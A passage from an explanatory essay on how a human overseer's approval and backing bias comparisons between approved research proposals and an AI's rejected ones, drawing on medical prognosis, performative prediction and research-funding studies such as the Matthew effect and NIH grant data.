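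The lab can separate the two explanations only by changing which projects it backs. If it fully backs ten projects in Y and five succeed, the odds shift towards the backing explanation by a factor of about 9. If only two succeed, they shift towards the quality explanation by a factor of about 7. Withdrawing backing from some projects in X would also work, but would do more harm to the lab's research. Random override changes which projects get backed systematically, by giving full backing to rejected proposals chosen at random.

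The calculation assumes that the record contains only successes and failures. If a project's notes also showed that it ran out of computing time just before a promising result, that would be evidence for the backing explanation. Labs that keep only a table of outcomes lose this evidence.

### When a poor prognosis ends treatment

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If tests suggest that a patient will not recover, the doctors and family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Mertens, King and colleagues (2022) describe an imagined case of this kind in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*. They think the decision can be highly reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out.

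To estimate how often this might happen, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 experts to review 1,431 deaths at one centre. Most of the patients had died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis. The rest had died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and doctors might have held back treatment in those cases too. In 64% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had at least a 1% chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. All the experts on a case agreed about this in only 16% of cases.

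The typical expert estimate was below 1%, so these figures don't show that most of the prognoses were wrong. But the experts had gained their experience in the same conditions, without seeing what would have happened to such patients, so their estimates can't settle the question. The outcomes alone are even less conclusive. In the whole group of 2,391 patients, 26% had a good outcome, but that figure would have been 86% if all 1,431 patients whose deaths the experts reviewed had recovered instead.

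Patients whose treatment continued provide better evidence. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. Two thirds had died or were severely disabled a year later. Of the 16 patients with at least two unfavourable test results within 14 days, none had a good outcome. Earlier or single results were less reliable. In the first week, missing eye reflexes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome in 5 of the 29 tested patients who went on to do well.

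The poor prognosis was therefore often correct from the start, at least when doctors based it on several tests and waited long enough. Goetze and colleagues cite studies from South Korea and Italy that found the same for pairs of unfavourable tests. However, the German study excluded 39 patients from whom doctors withdrew life support early, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. Their test results were worse than those of the patients in the study. An overseer could likewise be right to think poorly of a proposal, even though rejecting it guaranteed that it would fail. The overseer's opinion is easier to test than a prognosis, since a lab can revive a rejected proposal.

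### How long a false ranking lasts

Some false beliefs correct themselves. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested this in an online music market where 12,207 people could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. Once the songs had a real popularity ranking, Salganik and Watts reversed it for some later participants, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular and vice versa.

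For most songs the false ranking was self-fulfilling, and their apparent popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. Even so, the deception made popularity match the songs' appeal less closely than before and led people to download fewer songs overall.

The best songs recovered only because some people tried them despite their low rank. Van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such choices can spread. Many people follow the crowd, but some choose what they think is best, and each of their choices makes the better option look a little more popular to the people who come next. The better option can eventually take the lead, even from far behind.

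An excellent research idea could recover in the same way if colleagues were free to try it. Trying it would be harder than trying a song, because a song takes a few minutes to hear and an idea may take months to test. A rejected proposal tried on a small budget may also perform badly for lack of backing, whereas a song sounds the same whatever its rank. The music experiment therefore suggests that outstanding rejected ideas have some chance of recovering, but that merely good ones may not recover. If nobody is allowed to work on rejected proposals, even the outstanding ones cannot recover.

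### Forecasts that learn from their own effects

So far the overseer has been a person whose confidence grows. A lab could also train a model on its past results to predict which proposals will succeed, and use the predictions to decide which to back. King and Mertens call this an outcome feedback loop, because the effects of old predictions become the evidence for new ones.

Machine-learning researchers study such loops under the name **performative prediction**, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced for predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. A model θ* is **performatively stable** if it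 has the lowest average error on the data that it produces:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ*).

If the lab retrains a stable model on its own results, it gets the same model back. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such a model as shaping the data so that its predictions look optimal in hindsight.

A coin-flipping example by Perdomo and colleagues is easy to adapt to research. Suppose that proposals of type A succeed 60% of the time and those of type B 40% when the lab's forecasts for both are equal. For each point the forecast for A rises above 50%, A gains backing that raises its success rate by 0.3 points, and B's success rate falls by the same amount. The lab begins by forecasting 50% for both types and observes 60% and 40%. It updates its forecasts to match, and the resulting shift in backing moves the success rates to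 63% and 37%. After a few more rounds the forecasts settle at about 64% and 36%, where they match the results exactly. The gap between the types has grown from 20 points under equal forecasts to nearly 29, and the lab has no reason to revise its forecasts because they are accurate.

A stable forecast isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In this example, forecasting 75% and 25% gives the lowest average squared error. The actual success rates then become 67.5% and 32.5%, so the forecasts are too extreme, but the outcomes have become lopsided enough to be easier to predict. With equal numbers of both types, the average success rate stays at 50%, so the better forecasting score brings the lab no additional successes.

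Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the measure of error is suitably curved and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Yes-or-no approval can break the second condition, because a tiny change in two forecasts may move all the backing from one direction to the other. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, it may also settle far from the best solution, or at different points depending on where it began. Directions X and Y are an extreme case of this dependence on the starting point if the backing explanation is right. A lab that had started by backing Y would have seen Y succeed 50% of the time and X 20%, and would have been just as sure that Y was the better direction.

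### Accurate predictions that do harm

Accuracy can even improve while decisions get worse. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to spare more dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because they have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the people it would have helped.

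As an invented example, suppose that when everyone received treatment, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survived six months. Under the new policy, 60% and 20% survive. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, because more of the patients with a poor forecast die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens under ordinary conditions. They consider two groups of patients who were previously either all treated or all untreated, and a new policy that treats only the group for which a model forecasts better survival. If the treatment helps both groups, the model's ability to tell survivors from non-survivors will stay the same or improve, even if it was poor to begin with. The new policy helps the group that gains treatment if nobody was treated before, but harms the group that loses it if everybody was. Similarly, a lab that stops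 backing half its projects may find that its forecasts become more accurate as its research gets worse.

A prediction can also make itself less accurate. If doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and treat them successfully, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model looks less accurate. Likewise, an overseer who gives extra help to the weakest-looking proposals could seem a poor judge while raising the lab's overall success.

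Checking whether forecasts match actual success rates is more revealing. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model whose forecasts match the results both before and after its introduction can't have improved decisions, because it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment had no effect. A lab could apply this check when it changes its approval rules, but a lab that has always backed X and never Y has no earlier period for comparison. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing the outcomes of all their patients with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it.

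## How does approval distort the comparison with the AI's rejected proposals?

To find out whether its overseer or its AI picks better projects, a lab can compare the success rate of proposals the overseer approved with that of proposals the AI favoured but the overseer rejected. Only the approved projects had full backing, so the gap between the two rates reflects both the overseer's skill at choosing and the effect of that backing. Simple algebra can separate the two effects, but there are two correct ways to do it, and they usually give different answers.

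As an example, take 100 approved and 100 rejected proposals with the following chances of success.

| | With backing | Without backing | Approval effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved proposals | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Rejected proposals | 45% | 15% | 30 points |
| Selection difference | 5 points | 10 points | |

The lab backed the approved proposals and ran the rejected ones on spare resources, so its record contains only the 50% success rate for approved proposals and the 15% rate for rejected ones, a gap of 35 points. If both groups had full backing, the overseer's skill at choosing proposals would produce a gap of only 5 points.

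### Two ways to split the gap

As before, Y(1) is a proposal's result with approval, Y(0) is its result without, and A is 1 for an approved proposal and 0 for a rejected one. The recorded gap is

E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0].

One way to split it is to ask how the approved proposals would have done without backing. Adding and subtracting that unseen rate, E[Y(0) | A = 1], gives

gap = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + (E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]).

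The gap in success between approved and rejected proposals is the effect of approval on the approved projects plus the difference there would have been between the two groups if neither had received backing. In the example, approval accounts for 25 of the 35-point gap, and the other 10 points would have existed without backing.

Alternatively, one can ask how the rejected proposals would have done with backing. Adding and subtracting E[Y(1) | A = 0] gives

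gap = (E[Y(1) | A = 1] − E[Y(1) | A = 0]) + E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 0].

The gap of 35 now has two parts. Selection accounts for 5, which is the difference that would remain if both groups had full backing, and the other 30 is the approval effect that the rejected proposals missed.

The two splits give different answers because backing would have added 30 points to the rejected proposals but added only 25 to the approved ones. The approved proposals therefore lead by 10 points if no proposal is backed, but by only 5 if all are. Perhaps this overseer prefers proposals that are already well worked out, which leave a skilled colleague less to fix.

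Even a careful lab can get this wrong. Suppose it measures the approval effect on its approved projects, perhaps by withdrawing backing from a few of them at random, and gets 25 points. It subtracts this from 35 and reports that the overseer's picks are 10 points better. That is correct if no project gets backing, but a lab that intends to back whatever it picks will see a lead of only 5 points.

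Economists have the same difficulty with the gap between men's and women's average pay, which they often split into a part that education and other characteristics explain and a part that they don't. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (Flachaire and Picard, 2025) shows how the split depends on the "reference outcome", meaning what people would earn if employers valued everyone's characteristics equally. That could mean paying women like men, paying men like women, or something in between. In the comparison with the AI's rejected proposals, a reference halfway between backing and no backing would split the 35 points into an approval effect of 27.5 and a selection difference of 7.5.

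Flachaire and Picard argue that the choice of reference should depend on assumptions about how the economy works. A lab should base the choice on its plans. If the chosen projects will get the full budget, full backing is the natural reference and the overseer's advantage is 5 points. The 10-point figure would suit a lab that wants someone who can spot ideas that work on a small budget.

### What happens to the rejected proposals

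We have assumed so far that every rejected proposal runs on spare resources. In practice, some never run, some become part of other projects, and some succeed years later in another lab. The size of the recorded gap between approved and rejected proposals depends heavily on which of these happens, even if the proposals are the same.

| What happens to the rejected proposals | Approved | Rejected | Recorded gap |
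|---|---|---|---|
| All get full backing | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Nobody runs them, and they count as failures | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| All run on a small leftover budget | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
| Ten ideas go into approved projects, and the other 90 proposals run on leftovers | 60% | 13.5% | 46.5 points |
| Other labs fully back the most promising fifth, and only those count | 50% | 60% | −10 points |

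When nobody runs a rejected proposal, counting it as a failure gives the overseer the largest unearned advantage, because it treats an untested idea as one that didn't work. Leaving the proposal out avoids that mistake but also removes the comparison. Research funders mostly leave such proposals out. According to the Good Science Project, which writes about how governments fund research, public agencies almost never show what they chose not to fund.

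*Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* (Decullier, Huot and Chapuis, 2014) shows how much the treatment of untried projects can matter. It followed up clinical research projects that hospitals had submitted to a national competition in 2000. Eight to ten years later, investigators reported on 87 projects that had won funding and 279 that had not. About 90% of the winning projects had started, compared with 40% of the others.

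If a project that never started counts as a failure, 54% of the projects that won funding and 24% of those turned down led to a published paper. Among the projects that started, the figures were 63% and 61%. Decullier and colleagues conclude that the funding determined whether a project began, but made no difference to publication after that.

Neither comparison isolates the judges' skill. The 30-point gap counts projects that lacked money as if they lacked merit. The 2-point gap compares nearly all the approved projects with the minority of rejected ones whose investigators had found money elsewhere or cared enough to go ahead without it. These may well have been the better rejected projects, in which case the gap understates the judges' skill. Investigators of rejected projects were also less likely to reply to the survey (73% did, against 86% for approved projects), and nobody knows what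 happened to the projects of those who didn't reply.

An analyst could try to estimate how the untried proposals would have performed from the results of similar approved ones. This works only if the overseer based decisions on information that the analyst also has. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) discusses this problem for decision makers such as judges, who may act on information outside the recorded data. An overseer who saw a similar idea fail in a meeting two years earlier has such information.

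**The proposal runs on a small leftover budget.** This is the unequal outcome described earlier, which *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) calls an "intervention effect". In the example, it adds 30 points to the overseer's apparent advantage.

A project "without backing" usually still has some resources. Decullier and Chapuis (2006), in *Impact of funding on biomedical research*, tracked studies submitted to a regional committee in Lyon in 1997. Of 48 studies with no acknowledged funding, 30 started anyway. Decullier and Chapuis suspect that hospitals were unknowingly paying for some of them through staff and facilities. Six years later, only 12 of the 30 were finished, compared with 62% of the studies that had started with at least one funder. An AI's rejected proposals could similarly run on a lab's idle processors, so Y(0) will depend on how much spare capacity the lab has.

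AI research probably leaves fewer rejected proposals untested than medicine does, and gives more of them underpowered tests, because small computer experiments are so cheap. In Kanke's *rTaste* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can tell which experiments are worth running, a single agent could propose five small experiments and have them carried out for about $15 on average. Full-scale tests cost more, so more rejected proposals go without them. The research agent *EviGraph* (2026) runs full-scale experiments only on the hypotheses that pass a filter, so, as Kanke points out, nobody checks its expectations about the others at full scale.

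**An approved project absorbs the idea.** A team may borrow the best part of a rejected proposal without reviving the proposal. The table assumes that each of ten borrowed ideas leads to success in an approved project that would otherwise have failed. These ideas raise the overseer's success rate to 60%, while the ten rejected proposals they came from count as failures.

Giving the AI all the credit would also be a mistake, since a full team worked on the borrowed ideas. In the diamond laboratory where Mansouri and colleagues let AI agents choose the research, the same basic idea appears among the 75 rejected proposals and, after a critique and a rewrite, as the only accepted one. It is hard to say how much of the final result came from the original proposal. A lab could at least record which rejected proposals an approved project drew on, so that nobody counts those proposals as plain failures.

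**Someone else may later try a rejected proposal.** If it succeeds and the lab never hears about it, the lab still records it as a failure, and the overseer looks better than they should. If the lab does hear about such attempts, the bias usually runs the other way, because other labs pick up the rejected ideas that look most promising, and successes are easier to hear about than failures. In the table, the rejected proposals appear to beat the approved ones by 10 points, although they would lose by 5 if all of them were tried.

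The French figures contain a real example of this pattern. Decullier and colleagues' counts imply that 73 of the projects that lost in 2000 had money from another source or another year's competition, and that 43 of these, or 59%, led to a paper, compared with 54% of the winners. Of the 206 projects with no declared funding, 11% led to a paper. The other funders also had to choose, and they may have chosen well, so these figures don't show that the judges had no skill or that funding alone determined which projects led to papers.

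Later attempts also benefit from better tools. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. If an overseer rejected a proposal in March and somebody tried it in October, they would have had help from much more capable agents than a project that ran in the spring. Success would show that the idea was workable in October, but the overseer may have been right that it wasn't in March.

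### How approval flatters the AI

The overseer's approval improves the AI's record in the same way. Suppose all 200 proposals in the example came from the AI. The lab could truthfully announce that half of the AI's approved projects succeeded. But if the AI had run all 200 itself on spare resources, only 20% would have succeeded.

The 50% success rate therefore consists of 20 percentage points that the AI's proposals would have achieved unaided, 5 from the overseer picking better-than-average proposals, and 25 from backing. If the lab fully backed all 200 proposals, and had enough staff to do so without spreading them thinner, the success rate would be 47.5%, so most of the inflation comes from backing. Someone who sees the 50% and lets the AI work unsupervised on a small budget will probably get a lower success rate than they expected.

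Most of what labs know about their AI systems' research ideas probably comes from projects that people approved. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which covered four leading AI labs in early 2026. METR saw no sign that these labs were leaving research priorities or budgets to their agents.

Approval can also make an accurate forecast look wrong. In the example, suppose the AI correctly gave the approved proposals a 25% chance of succeeding without help. Anyone checking this forecast against the record would see a 50% success rate and think the AI was too pessimistic.

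*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in child welfare, where software helps call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If an investigation prevents further trouble, the record shows a case that turned out well, so a correct warning would look like a false alarm, as with the heart-attack predictions mentioned earlier. Software trained on such records will underestimate the danger to similar children when nobody investigates. Similarly, a research agent trained on its approved projects would predict that proposals of the kind overseers like tend to work, even though many of them work only with an overseer's help.

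### When the success rate understates the overseer's judgement

The recorded gap in success between approved and rejected proposals equals the gap if both groups had full backing, plus the amount by which approval would have raised the rejected proposals' measured success. If backing would have helped the rejected proposals, the record overstates how well the overseer chose. It understates this only if approval would have lowered their measured success, for example because the lab tests approved projects more strictly. Suppose that 15% of the rejected proposals pass an agent's own lenient test, but only 10% would have passed the lab's strict one even with full backing. The record then makes the overseer's advantage look 5 percentage points smaller than it is.

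Strictness can easily matter that much. In Kanke's study, each agent set a numerical threshold before its experiment ran, and the experiment "passed" if the result was above it. Agents working independently on one research paper proposed four tests of the same idea, and all three AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three of the tests had a threshold of a 5 percentage point difference and passed, while the fourth had a threshold of 8 and failed.

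Overseers who back riskier work can look worse than they are for a different reason. Suppose an overseer approves ambitious proposals, which succeed 30% of the time with backing and 5% without. The rejected proposals are safe extensions of known results, which would succeed 60% of the time with backing and succeed 40% of the time on leftover resources. The recorded success rate is then 10 points lower for the approved proposals than for the rejected ones.

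Approval still inflates the comparison in this case, because with equal backing the approved projects' success rate would be 30 points below that of the rejected proposals. But if one ambitious success is worth five ordinary ones, 100 approved projects produce the equivalent of 150 ordinary successes, while 100 rejected proposals with full backing would produce 60. An overseer judged on success rate alone would learn to stop approving ambitious work.

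Kanke found some evidence of this trade-off. Two of the six AI models proposed most of the experiments that went beyond the source paper in a way that wasn't obvious, and they also set stricter tests. Their sound experiments passed 25% of the time. Two other large models stayed closer to the paper and passed 52% of the time. Half of the sound experiments that failed were still informative, mostly as evidence against the idea under test. (AI models made all of these judgements, so they may not match what human experts would think.)

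Even when ideas get equal backing, a difference in success can be a poor guide to their quality. In the same study, every experiment ran under the same limits, whatever rank its agent had given it, so backing can't explain why the agents' first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. But the first choices were no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new, and they were often just experiments likely to come out as expected.

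### Should the overseer's support count?

Overseers might object to having their support subtracted like this, because supporting a project is part of their job. A good overseer finds the right specialist, notices a flawed control and keeps the team going after a bad month. Choosing a project and supporting it may also be hard to separate, since an overseer may approve a proposal because they can see how to make it work.

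Whether support should count depends on what the lab wants to know, and there are at least three different things it might be asking.

A comparison of whose ideas were better should exclude the effect of support, because the lab could have given support to either set of proposals. In the example, the overseer's picks were better by 5 points. A developer who wants to train an AI to recognise good ideas should use this comparison.

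The objection is right if the question is whose decisions worked, given the support available. Half of the approved projects succeeded, but only a quarter would have without backing, and an overseer who supplied that help deserves credit for it. How much credit depends on the kind of help. A critique that saves an experiment is the overseer's own work, but anybody in the same position could have handed out the lab's computing power. It is therefore fair to compare the overseer with another who has the same budget. The AI's 15% is weak evidence about its decisions, because the lab never supported them.

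The overseer picked the better ideas, but the lab would have had more successes if it had backed the AI's rejected proposals instead. The approved projects produced 50 successes and the rejected ones produced 15, for a total of 65. If the lab had backed the rejected proposals instead, they would have produced 45 successes and the overseer's choices would have produced 25, for a total of 70. Moving the support would lose 25 successes among the overseer's choices but gain 30 among the AI's.

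This result assumes that the lab keeps running the unbacked proposals on leftover resources, and that the overseer supports the AI's choices as well as their own. If the lab drops the unbacked proposals, the overseer's choice wins by 50 to 45. People may also put less effort into a project they argued against, and if that lowered the success rate of the AI's favourites from 45% to 40%, the advantage of swapping would disappear. A developer deciding how much control to give an AI over the research budget needs to know how well overseers would support its choices, which can't be determined from the recorded gap or the 5-point difference.

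### Overseers who choose what they can best help

An excellent overseer can have a record that looks mediocre. *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a chapter of the economics textbook *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, describes a hypothetical perfect doctor who knows how long each of ten cancer patients would live after surgery and after chemotherapy, and always picks the better treatment. Surgery adds an average of 4.4 years for the patients who receive it, but it looks slightly harmful because they live 7 years on average and the chemotherapy patients live 7.4. The doctor's choices give the ten patients an average of 7.2 years, compared with 5.6 if all had received surgery and 5 if all had received chemotherapy.

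A research overseer could do something similar by leaving strong proposals to run without the lab's support and giving that support to those that need it. Suppose the approved proposals succeed 50% of the time with backing and 10% without, while the rejected ones succeed 60% of the time with backing and 50% without. The recorded success rates would be the same for both groups, although with equal backing the approved proposals would do 10 points worse. But with 100 proposals in each group, the overseer's choice produces 100 successes, while backing the rejected group instead would produce only 70.

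There is a simple measure of this skill. The overall success rate of a set of proposals is

E[Y(0)] + P(A = 1) × E[Y(1) − Y(0)] + Cov(A, Y(1) − Y(0)),

where P(A = 1) is the share of proposals that get backing. The first two terms give the success rate the lab would get by handing out the same amount of backing by lottery. The covariance at the end is positive if backing tends to go to the proposals that gain most from it. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) uses the same covariance to explain how differences between social groups can arise when one group's members are more likely to get a treatment that suits them.

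For the overseer who backs the proposals that need help, the sum is 30% + 12.5% + 7.5% = 50%, so their choices beat a lottery by 7.5 points. For the overseer in the main example, it is 20% + 13.75% − 1.25% = 32.5%. This overseer is good at judging ideas but does 1.25 points worse than a lottery at deciding where help would matter.

Coston and colleagues also distinguish between finding the cases at greatest risk and finding those that would respond best to help. Child welfare workers have to look for the children in most danger, whether or not an investigation is likely to succeed. A research lab has more freedom to choose its goal, but it should decide which skill it wants from overseers before it scores them. Otherwise, an overseer told to find the best ideas but judged on total output may be punished for doing what the lab asked.

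### Rejections that a success rate doesn't score

Overseers also reject proposals for reasons that have little to do with their chance of success, such as wanting a broader range of research. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is safe but all depend on the same unproven assumption. If the assumption is wrong, all ten may be wrong. An overseer might sensibly turn down an eleventh such paper in favour of a less certain project that tests the assumption. In a comparison of success rates, the rejected paper would count as a good proposal that the overseer missed.

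Overseers also reject proposals for safety reasons. Suppose the overseer turned down 10 of the 100 rejected proposals because they were dangerous, perhaps because they would have let an AI system practise attacks on real computer networks. Dangerous proposals can be very likely to work, so imagine that 9 of the 10 would have succeeded with full backing. If the rejected group as a whole would have succeeded 45% of the time, the other 90 would have succeeded 40% of the time. The overseer's advantage over the proposals they rejected on scientific grounds is then 10 points, but including the dangerous ones cuts it to 5, so rejecting dangerous proposals makes the overseer look like a worse judge of research.

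A safety rejection has to be judged by the harm it prevented, which nobody observes if the rejection works. Running the proposal with full backing could cause that harm. The practical answer is to leave these decisions out of the comparison and review them separately. The diamond laboratory did something like this by having one agent judge scientific merit and another check each experiment against preset limits, such as those on voltage and power.

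If labs keep safety decisions separate, an overseer who wants to protect their record could call any doubtful rejection a safety matter. Labs can make this harder by requiring overseers to record their reason when they reject a proposal, before anyone knows how it would have turned out, and by having someone else check a sample of the reasons.

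## How large is the effect in human research funding?

Winning a research grant makes a scientist much more likely to win further grants. But when researchers compared scientists who only just won with those who only just lost, they found little sign that the grant led to more or better papers. They also found that proposals a funder first passed over and later funded did about as well as its first choices, or slightly worse. These results come from funders' own records, which are the best evidence available on the size of the approval effect because some funders rank their proposals and keep the rankings.

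Because the same proposal cannot be both funded and refused, researchers compare funded and refused proposals that reviewers thought equally good, or funded proposals that reviewers ranked differently.

| Comparison | Roughly equal | Different | What a gap in results measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals just above and just below the funding line | Merit | Funding | The approval effect near the line |
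| A funder's first choices and proposals it passed over but paid for later | Funding | Reviewers' ranking, and often the size of the grant | The selection difference near the line |
| Funded proposals with better and worse review scores | Funding | Reviewers' ranking | Whether reviewers can rank the work they approve |

### Just above and just below the line

A funder with money for 20 grants has to reject the proposal ranked 21st, even if reviewers could hardly tell it from the one ranked 20th. If the two applicants' careers then diverge, the grant is the most likely reason.

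*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) followed recent PhD graduates who had applied for a €250,000 early-career grant from the Dutch national research council. The council awards the grant strictly by rank, which suits the paper's comparison of the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much as the narrow losers from four larger Dutch and European grants, a gap of about €180,000 without counting the first grant. After four years, the gap had been only €40,000. Applicants with neighbouring ranks on the same side of the funding line did about equally well later, so small differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap.

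The top-ranked applicants went on to receive €450,000 more than the bottom-ranked. Of that difference, €180,000, or 40%, arises at the funding line, between applicants who narrowly won the grant and those who narrowly missed it. The panels created that part by awarding the grant, so the full difference overstates how well they spot talent.

Bol and colleagues found that the funding gap arose because narrow winners won later grants more often than narrow losers. Their later grants were no larger. In the scheme's next competition, for midcareer scientists, 26% of the narrow winners eventually got a grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Part of the difference was that only 40% of the losers applied for the midcareer grant, compared with 59% of the winners. The losers were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad.

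A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. The share of people who win is the share who apply multiplied by the success rate of those who do:

losers: 40% × 25% = 10%

winners: 59% × 44% = 26%.

If the losers had applied as often as the winners, and a quarter of those applying had still succeeded, about 15% of the losers would have won. Their lower application rate then accounts for 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. It accounts for 8 points if we use the winners' success rate of 44% instead. The estimate depends on which group's success rate we use, as it does when we split the gap between approved and rejected proposals. Both figures could be too high if the losers who didn't apply had weaker ideas for their next project.

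The remaining difference comes from the success rates of those who applied. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had made the winners better scientists by then. Higher-ranked applicants published more and received more citations both before and after the competition, with no jump at the funding line in either period. The first grant may have helped the winners through its prestige, or by giving them time to write a better second proposal. The data can't separate these explanations.

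The size of the approval effect thus depends heavily on how success is measured. A narrow win more than doubled later funding but made no visible difference to papers or citations. An AI lab that counts a project as successful if it led to a larger follow-up project is using a measure like later funding, and should expect approval to inflate it. Approval may also inflate success measured by job title, since 28% of the narrow winners were full professors ten to sixteen years after the competition, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

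A larger project has since repeated the analysis with more than 80,000 applications to seven funders in Canada, the UK, Denmark, Luxembourg and Austria. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the 'Matthew effect' in science funding holds true* reports that early winners were again more likely to win later. The reason may vary by place, though. Luxembourg's national research fund (FNR) reports in *Back to Research with Impact* that its early winners had the usual advantage, but that earlier funding didn't lead to higher review scores. Prestige among reviewers is therefore an unlikely explanation there.

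### Losers who did better

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, scientists who narrowly missed a grant even seemed to do better later than those who narrowly won one. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) examined junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, the agency's main research grant. It compared 561 who scored just well enough for funding with 623 who just missed. The two groups were indistinguishable beforehand on all 11 characteristics the study measured, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

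Among those who kept applying for NIH money, winners and losers published about the same number of papers over ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the losers' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. The losers kept a similar lead in the following five years. Their papers were also more likely to report clinical trials or to be cited by later trials.

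The losers managed this with a little less money. An R01 was worth an average of $1.3 million over five years, but the losers received only $0.29 million less from the NIH than the winners in that time. Many of them must have won other NIH grants soon afterwards or had their proposals funded despite the score. By the second five years, the difference in NIH funding had disappeared.

One objection is that losing a first grant drives some people out. If the weakest leave, the losers who remain will be better on average than the winners without anyone having improved. A year after the decision, the share still active in the NIH system was indeed about 11 percentage points lower among losers than among winners.

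Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting winners from their data until the same share of each group remained. They didn't delete winners at random. They removed those who had published the most papers with the fewest hits, which raised the hit rate of the remaining winners and gave them an artificial advantage. The losers' papers still had 17% higher odds of being hits. The test is a hard one, because it treats the losers who left as though they would have been among the worst performers. (It does assume that losing only ever pushed people out. If a setback made some determined people stay who would have drifted away after a win, deleting winners wouldn't correct for that.)

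A funder may also want to count the people who left. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of every 100 winners and 79 of every 100 losers stay, that each of them publishes 20 papers, and that those who leave publish nothing. At the hit rates for the first five years, the winners will produce about 239 hits and the losers about 254. The losers' advantage is 21% per paper but only 6% per original applicant. Anyone who looked only at the rejected scientists who carried on would miss most of the harm rejection did.

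The evidence suggests that a narrow win adds little to the quality of a scientist's later papers. In the Dutch and American data, it also did not visibly increase their number. The evidence that rejection improves research is weaker. An early summary of the seven-funder project, *Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding*, describes results that cast some doubt on the losers' later advantage, and the Luxembourg fund found no such advantage among its own applicants.

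### Losing once is not the same as having no money

Funded NIH applicants near the cutoff are often about as productive as unfunded ones, as Park, Lee and Kim explain in *Project Selection in NIH* (2014). The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, who investigated NIH grants in 2011, thought this might be because unfunded applicants could easily find money elsewhere.

If so, these studies measure the effect of winning a particular grant, not of having money. The losing applicants already had laboratories, colleagues and often other grants, and they could revise a good proposal and submit it again. These advantages may matter a great deal. In the French hospital competition described earlier, losing projects with other funding led to papers far more often than those with none declared, though the other funders may also have picked the better projects.

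For applicants who narrowly missed a grant, the outcome without it, Y(0), reflects any support they found afterwards. If that support is nearly as good as the grant, the grant's effect, Y(1) − Y(0), will be close to zero even if the research would have been impossible without any money. A small difference between narrow winners and losers therefore doesn't mean that backing is unimportant.

### When the NIH funded proposals it had passed over

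In 2009 the NIH got the chance to reverse some of its rejections. To fight the recession, Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, which gave the agency $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25–30 billion. The NIH spent $1.73 billion of this on existing proposals that reviewers had thought worth funding but that the regular budget couldn't cover. Scientists had written nearly all of these proposals for ordinary competitions, before anyone knew there would be extra money.

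Because both groups were funded, a difference in their results can reflect how the proposals were chosen rather than the effect of the money. The comparison approximates the selection difference under full backing, but only for proposals near the funding line, and the NIH did not back the two groups quite equally.

Park and colleagues compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 regular ones that had answered the same calls for proposals, judging each project by the citations to its most cited paper. The stimulus projects scored 9.9% lower per project and 13.8% lower per dollar. They were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the top 5% of the sample. But they were no more likely to produce nothing, so the regular projects' advantage came from their best results rather than from fewer failures.

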